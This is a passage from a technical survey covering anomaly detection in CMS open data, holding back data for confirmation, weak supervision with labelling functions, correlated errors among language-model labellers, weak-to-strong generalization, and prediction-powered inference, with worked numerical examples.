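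In *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data*, Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues (2025) tested a search that ends with a fit to a mass peak. The Upsilon is a particle made of a bottom quark and its antiquark. Its three main forms have masses around 10 GeV and sometimes decay into two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. In the public CMS data from 2016, the Upsilon is normally obvious, with a significance of 28σ. The researchers made it hard to find by keeping only muons with many other particles close by, which reduced the significance to 1.6σ.

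The window covered 9.0–10.6 GeV, with sidebands from 5.0 to 9.0 and from 10.6 to 16.0 GeV. CATHODE built the background template from three features: the muon pair's momentum perpendicular to the beam, and how close the path of each of the two muons came to the collision point. Muons from an Upsilon start at the collision point, while many background muons come from particles that travel some distance before they decay.

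| Selection | Significance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6σ |
| Best cut on a single feature | 4.1σ |
| Best cut on the classifier's score | 5.7σ |
| Events weighted by their estimated likelihood ratio | 6.4σ |

The last method weights each event by its likelihood ratio instead of discarding every event below a threshold, so events that look more like signal count for more. The researchers later tried 100 combinations of simple cuts and reached 5.5σ. But they already knew from the classifier which way to cut, and this figure does not account for the number of combinations they tried.

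They also tested the method on pairs of muons with the same charge, which should contain no signal, because an Upsilon decays into muons of opposite charge and other measurements practically rule out a particle near 10 GeV that decays into two muons of the same charge. In these pairs, no cut gave more than 2.4σ, and the weighted method gave 1.6σ. A classifier trained on opposite-charge pairs did not create a peak in the same-charge pairs. One trained on same-charge pairs did not increase the Upsilon's significance, so the improvement came from something that only the opposite-charge data contained.

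This control sample lacks one of the two main backgrounds, muon pairs that come directly from a virtual photon or a Z boson, because those pairs always have opposite charges. Gambhir and colleagues estimate that these pairs make up about half of the opposite-charge background, so a test on same-charge pairs cannot reveal a false peak from this half. They also generated 1,000 background-only datasets and found that the significances were reliable up to at least 3σ. They reported 6.4σ, well above that level, but the significance from the cut on the classifier's score stayed above 5σ when they changed the fitted curve or the width of the mass bins.

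The test also relied on knowing the answer. The researchers placed the window where the Upsilon was, and they chose the three features partly because these revealed it without producing false peaks. Some other sets of features did produce false peaks, which the researchers had not seen in their earlier studies of artificial data. In a search for an unknown particle, physicists would have to choose the features without this guidance and scan many windows. Gambhir and colleagues plan a full scan of the muon pair masses next.

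### Keeping some data for confirmation

When a search finds a significant excess, the natural next step is to study the selected events and design a targeted search for particles with the same properties. Amram and colleagues warn that this search has no valid p-value if it uses the same data. Suppose a random fluctuation produces 150 events where 100 were expected, an excess of 5σ, and many of them contain a 400 GeV jet. A search of the same data for 400 GeV jets would select many of those events again and seem to confirm the discovery.

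Physicists can correct an automatic search for its own selection effects by repeating it on background-only datasets. They cannot do this for a targeted search, because they would have to know which search they would have designed for every other possible fluctuation. Amram and colleagues still see some value in a targeted search of the same data as a robustness check, but they advise against reporting its p-value.

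A valid test needs events that played no part in the first search. An experiment that is still running can collect them later. If the dataset is complete, physicists have to set some of it aside before they start. Let $h$ be the share they set aside, and suppose the targeted search would be $k$ times as sensitive as the general one on the same amount of data. Significance grows as the square root of the amount of data, so the two searches are equally sensitive when

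$$k\sqrt{h} = \sqrt{1-h}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

If the targeted search is no better than the general one, this gives 50%. If the targeted search is twice as sensitive, which Amram and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption, this gives 20%. They therefore propose setting aside 20–50% of the data.

This makes the first search weaker. An excess that would reach 5σ in the full dataset should reach about 4.5σ in 80% of it and about 3.5σ in half. The loss would be larger for a classifier that trains on the signal region, because it would also have fewer signal events to learn from.

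Testing on new events guards against random fluctuations but not against a reference mismatch, which would produce a similar false excess in the held-out data. The targeted search therefore also needs a background estimate that does not rely on the same assumptions.

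## Labels from rules and from weaker models

Outside physics, people can often tell the true label of an example by looking at it, but labeling a million examples this way takes too long. A faster option is to label them all with an imperfect source, such as a set of hand-written rules, a small model or a large language model. Some of these labels will be wrong, and the mistakes usually follow patterns instead of being random.

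### Rules that vote

In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts write short programs called labelling functions. Each program applies one rule of thumb to an example and returns +1 for signal, −1 for background or 0 if the rule does not apply. To detect spam, one rule might return +1 for any message that mentions a lottery, and another might return −1 for any message from a saved contact. The rules can contradict each other, so the method needs a way to combine their votes.

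The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and three rules are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three rules are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%.$$

If all three rules agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single rule. Ratner and colleagues therefore train the final classifier on probabilities instead of fixed labels. A message with a 70% chance of being spam contributes 0.7 times the penalty for the label "spam" plus 0.3 times the penalty for the label "legitimate".

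A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single rule. If three independent rules are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The best way to combine independent votes is to give each rule the weight $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its accuracy. The weights here are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the two poor rules can never outvote the good one. But calculating these weights requires the accuracies, and there are no true labels to measure them with.

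### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The rules' accuracies can be inferred from how often the rules agree. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an iterative method for doing this with human observers. Fu, Chen and colleagues presented a direct formula in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020). The formula is easiest to follow if every rule votes on every message and is equally accurate on both classes.

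Let $v_i$ be the vote of rule $i$ and $Y$ the true class, both coded as +1 or −1. The product $v_i Y$ is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

$$a_i = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

Nobody can observe $a_i$, but anyone can calculate $m_{ij}$, the average product of the votes of two rules. Since $Y^2 = 1$, the product $v_i v_j$ equals $(v_i Y)(v_j Y)$. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

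$$m_{12} = a_1 a_2, \qquad m_{13} = a_1 a_3, \qquad m_{23} = a_2 a_3.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves $a_1^2$, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}.$$

Three rules with 70% accuracy each have $a = 0.4$. Any two of them agree on 58% of messages, so each $m$ is $0.58 - 0.42 = 0.16$. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.16} = 0.4$, the correct value. For the rules with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the averages are $m_{12} = m_{13} = 0.16$ and $m_{23} = 0.04$. The formula then gives $a_1 = 0.8$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

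The square root does not determine the sign. Three rules that are each right 30% of the time agree as often as three that are each right 70% of the time, so the method has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average. Estimating the accuracy of weak rules also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 messages, each $m$ has a standard error of about 0.03. This is small compared with 0.16, but the true $m$ is only 0.01 for rules with 55% accuracy, so the estimate would be mostly noise.

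Fu and colleagues' software, FlyingSquid, estimated the rules' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods on tasks with simple dependencies between rules, and its labels were as good or better.

### Rules that share their mistakes

Suppose someone writes rule 2 by copying rule 1, perhaps without noticing that two differently worded rules always give the same answer. They now agree on every message, so $m_{12} = 1$, while $m_{13}$ and $m_{23}$ are still 0.16. The formula gives

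$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{1 \times 0.16}{0.16}} = 1, \qquad a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1}} = 0.16.$$

The method estimates that the copied rules are always right and that rule 3 is right 58% of the time, but all three are right 70% of the time. Anyone who trusted these estimates would follow the copied rules and get 30% of the labels wrong, while believing that all of them were correct. Partial copying causes a smaller error. If rule 2 copies rule 1 on a random half of the messages and votes independently on the rest, $m_{12}$ is 0.58 and the estimated accuracy of rule 1 is 88%. More messages would not correct either error.

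With three rules, the three averages are just enough to determine the three accuracies, so they can't also be used to test whether the rules are independent. A fourth rule makes a test possible, because independence requires that $m_{12}\,m_{34} = m_{13}\,m_{24}$. If rules 1 and 2 are copies and the other two are independent, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.026. Ratner and colleagues let users declare known relationships between rules, for example that two rules are similar or that one corrects another's mistakes, and include these in the model.

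But no test of this kind can detect a mistake that all the rules share. If every rule responds to advertising, and some advertising is legitimate, the votes can still be independent once we know whether a message is an advertisement. The formula then gives each rule's accuracy at recognising advertising, which is a real pattern in the data but, as with a reference mismatch, not the one we want.

The guarantee in *Data Programming* also depends on a demanding condition, that the features carry no information about the class beyond what the votes provide. Suppose messages with a certain combination of votes have a 70% chance of being spam on average, but 90% if they contain a link and 50% if they don't. Both kinds of message get a probabilistic label of 70%, so a classifier cannot learn the difference from these labels. If the conditions hold, the error falls with the number of unlabelled examples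 as fast as it would with labelled ones, even with a fixed number of rules.

### Are the rules worth writing?

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a software system. In its user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. In several applications, Snorkel's models came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

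Other researchers then developed more elaborate ways to train on such labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, noticed that these methods still used true labels, often thousands of them, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They tested five methods on eight English text datasets and found that, without true labels for these choices, the trained models were no better than the rules' labels.

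The researchers then used the true labels for training instead. With about ten per class, a model trained only on these labels matched or beat one of the best weakly supervised methods in most of the classification tasks. The weakly supervised method used the same labels only to choose its settings, and it did better when there were fewer than five per class. Training first on the rules' labels and then on the true labels worked about as well as any of the elaborate methods. But with 50 true labels per class, this improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets compared with using the true labels alone.

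Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy, most having few classes, and that some of the rules were poor. They measured the crossover point, the number of true labels at which training on those labels alone matches the best method that also uses rules. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets. It was above 1,000 on two new ones, one with 77 kinds of banking question and one with 31 categories of product review. On a third new dataset, about unfair contract terms, training on all 200 available labels did not reach it.

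They also improved the rules for ChemProt, a collection of scientific abstracts in which the task is to identify how a chemical and a protein interact. After they consulted a doctoral student with knowledge of the field, the share of correct labels among those the rules assigned rose from 55% to 63%. The crossover point, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, rose from about 800 to 1,600. The table shows the accuracy with the improved rules:

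| True labels | Rules, then true labels | True labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| 200 | 68.5% | 58.5% |
| 401 | 72.6% | 68.4% |
| 803 | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| 1,607 | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels are only 13 per class, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient elsewhere. Rules are therefore most useful when there are many classes, when labelling needs an expert, or when someone can reuse the rules. Zhang and colleagues reused English rules by translating messages from other languages into English, which gave crossover points above 1,000 for Chinese and Japanese. Rules also need some hand labelling, because the researchers looked at 250 labelled examples to write those for the product reviews.

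In their comparison of ways to combine votes, a simple majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method did best, ahead of Snorkel and FlyingSquid. Estimating accuracies from agreement gave no consistent advantage over counting votes on these tasks, which is less encouraging for the theory.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label examples from a written description of the task, so it is an alternative to rules and human labellers. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did very well on general datasets, but on ChemProt it scored 27.4%, compared with 37.9% for automatically repaired rules. Labelling with GPT-4o also cost $254.

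Labels have since become much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. People labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled 24,774 for $28. The classifiers trained on the larger set did considerably better when tested against human judgements. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, did at least as well as the human labels.

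The advantage over human labels depended on the prompt. The successful prompt asked the same two questions that the human labellers had answered: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement, it marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile instead of 21.8%, and the advantage disappeared.

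People can also review selected labels from a language model. Wang and colleagues proposed this to make labelling more reliable and efficient, according to *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026). Choosing which labels to review by the model's stated confidence is risky because language models are systematically overconfident, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes. When several models label the same examples, simply combining their stated probabilities can let the most overconfident models dominate the result.

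Whether to train a classifier depends on how many true labels are available. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a trained classifier needs about 100 true labels on average to match a prompted language model, but sometimes needs thousands if there are only two classes.

*SALUS* (2026) still uses rules, in this case to look for wrong answers in tests of how well programs translate questions into database queries. Its rules check different things, such as the structure of a query and the results it returns, and none is reliable enough alone. Other projects have replaced the vote. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), for example, one model proposes candidates and a large language model accepts or rejects each one. The final evaluation still used human labels.

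### Nine votes that count as two

Language models tend to make the same mistakes because companies train them on much of the same text, so several models voting on a label are not independent rules. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

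Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ voters have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

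independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent voters. Methods that weight the models by accuracy, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and the independent result. People disagree on many of the items, which makes the "right" answer less certain. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes on an easier task where the majority was right 88.7% of the time.

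Knowing each rule's true accuracy does not solve this problem. Suppose rules 1 and 2 are copies of each other with an accuracy of 70%, and rule 3 is independent with an accuracy of 80%. The copies mark a message as spam and rule 3 marks it as legitimate. Treating all three as independent gives odds of $\tfrac73 \times \tfrac73 \times \tfrac14 = 1.36$, or a 58% chance of spam. The copies provide only one piece of evidence, so the correct odds are $\tfrac73 \times \tfrac14 = 0.58$, or a 37% chance, which changes the label from spam to legitimate.

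Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that such errors can persist no matter how many voters there are. Their method models the correlations and did better than the standard methods on three real datasets.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A classifier can outperform the models that labeled its training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a study in which several language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on these labels scored 5–9% higher than the language models.

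Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect at OpenAI for a different reason. Companies train language models partly on human judgements of their answers, and people may not be able to judge the work of a model much more capable than they are. The researchers replaced the people with a small model:

1. Train a weak model, the teacher, on true labels.
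2. Have it label new examples.
3. Train a strong model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, train another copy of the strong model on true labels.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the strong model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the strong model. A recovered fraction of zero means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a negative fraction means it is less accurate.

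On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an added training term that rewarded it for confident predictions, even where these contradicted the weaker model. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked well in every setting.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Strong models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. The strong models' training text also contained examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out.

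### When the student corrects its teacher

A student trained on the teacher's labels alone can be more accurate than the teacher only if it fails to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose two messages each have a 70% chance of being spam, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 50%. A student that treats the messages as alike fits these labels best by giving both the average, 70%. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.04 and the student's is zero. This improvement of 0.04 equals the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions.

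If the teacher gives both messages 90%, the student also learns 90% and corrects nothing. If the teacher correctly gives them 90% and 50%, the student's averaging introduces a squared error of 0.04. So disagreement with the teacher helps only if the student groups similar examples more accurately than the teacher does. Large models learn which texts are similar from their general training, which is a plausible reason they often make good students.

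*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Xu, Yao and colleagues derived a similar relation with fewer restrictions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025). In their analysis, the student does best when it approximates an average over the teachers that different training data would have produced, because averaging removes each teacher's accidental errors.

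Too much training can undo the correction. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simple image network learning from an even simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training but could get worse later. Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when pretrained language models learned from rule-based labels. The models at first fitted the true labels better than the rules' labels, even though they saw only the rules' labels, and then gradually learned the rules' mistakes.

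More labels from the teacher can also do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model. The student outperformed the teacher only if the number of labels was within a certain range. With too few labels it learned too little, and with too many it reproduced the teacher's random errors. The student therefore does not have to be the stronger model to outperform its teacher, which fits the result on media bias.

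How much a student can improve on its teacher varies widely. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found conditions under which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so making the teacher's error ten times smaller would make the student's a hundred times smaller. Under other conditions, the student did not improve on the teacher. These results concern simplified networks, so they explain how a student can correct its teacher's errors but do not predict how much a particular language model will gain.

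### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of examples it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 types of distortion. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types.

Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student trains first on examples that all the teachers label the same way. The program then adjusts each teacher's weight while it trains the student. The best teacher usually received the highest weight, although the program had no true labels. On data that differed from the teachers' training data, RAVEN did over 30% better than the alternatives. Starting with unanimous labels helps only if the teachers do not all make the same mistake. Most of these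 teachers differed only in their random starting points, so a mistake from their common training data could survive.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead discarded labels that were probably wrong. They trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct, using a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They then applied this network to other sets of questions and kept only the labels it rated highest. One teacher, with an accuracy of 43.1%, gave these results for a student 13 times its size:

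| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Teacher's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Teacher's labels, filtered | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure a student's improvement from its own performance before training, instead of from its teacher's. By this measure, the student gained 12% of the possible improvement from the random labels and 96% from the filtered ones. Burns and colleagues' formula would give 83% and 99%, because the student was far ahead of its teacher before training. Under that formula, a student can appear to recover most of the gap after learning almost nothing from the labels.

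Across eight pairs of models, the filtered labels recovered 93–114% of the possible improvement on such questions, compared with 12–91% for random ones. But the filter needs true labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### What a few true labels buy

Researchers also use machine labels directly, for example to estimate what share of comments is hostile. Systematic labeling errors then bias the estimate. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, the estimated share ranged from 21.8% to 32.0% depending on the model and prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses using labels from 18 language models. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result.

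A small number of true labels can correct such estimates. Suppose a language model marks 30% of 100,000 comments as hostile. People check 200 comments drawn at random and find that 22% are hostile, while the model marks 28% of the same comments. The model overstates the share by 6 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is

$$30\% + (22\% - 28\%) = 24\%.$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method with valid confidence intervals, whatever the quality of the model. *PERRY* (2025) gives the basic formula as

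$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat f(x_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's label, coded here as 1 for hostile and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the true label, $N$ is the size of the full set and $n$ is the number of checked examples.

The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong about individual comments. Suppose it wrongly marked 16 of the 200 comments as hostile and missed 4 that were. The standard error of the estimate would then be 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the 200 human labels alone. Reaching 2.2 points without the model would take about 356 human labels. But if the model wrongly marked 36 and missed 24, the correction would still be 6 points and the standard error would be 3.8 points, so it would be better to ignore the model.

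*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the predictions according to their quality. In the example, the estimate is 22% plus a weight $\lambda$ times the difference between 30% and 28%. The basic method uses $\lambda = 1$, and ignoring the model means $\lambda = 0$. The weight estimated from the data is about 0.7 for the better model, which gives 23.4%, and about 0.2 for the worse one, which gives 22.4%. The standard errors are then 2.0 and 2.9 points, so using the worse model does not make the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

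When a language model judges the answers of another model that is at least as capable, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, according to a proof by Dorner and colleagues that Kohli cites.

All of this assumes that the checked examples are a random draw from the target population. Suppose that people instead check 100 comments that the better model marked and 100 that it did not, in order to see more hostile ones. About 37% of the checked comments would be hostile, while the model marked 50% of them, so the same correction would give $30 + (37 - 50) = 17\%$. Because the researchers chose how to select the comments, they can repair the estimate by weighting the hostile rate in each group by that group's true share, 30% or 70%, which gives 23.4% again.

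Hakimi and colleagues' human labels came from a sample of this kind. They chose the comments for human labelling so that the single-question prompt had marked 40% of them as hostile, compared with 30.2% of the whole collection. They note that GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of all the comments as hostile, close to the 21.7% that people found in the evaluation set. But people would probably have found a smaller share in the whole collection, about 16% if every comment they considered hostile was among those the prompt had marked.

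Weighting cannot help if nobody knows how the checked examples differ from the rest. Suppose the 200 checked comments come from last year, and the model now overstates the share by 10 points because people have started to use new slang. The true share is 20%, but the estimate is still 24%. Checking more of last year's comments would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.
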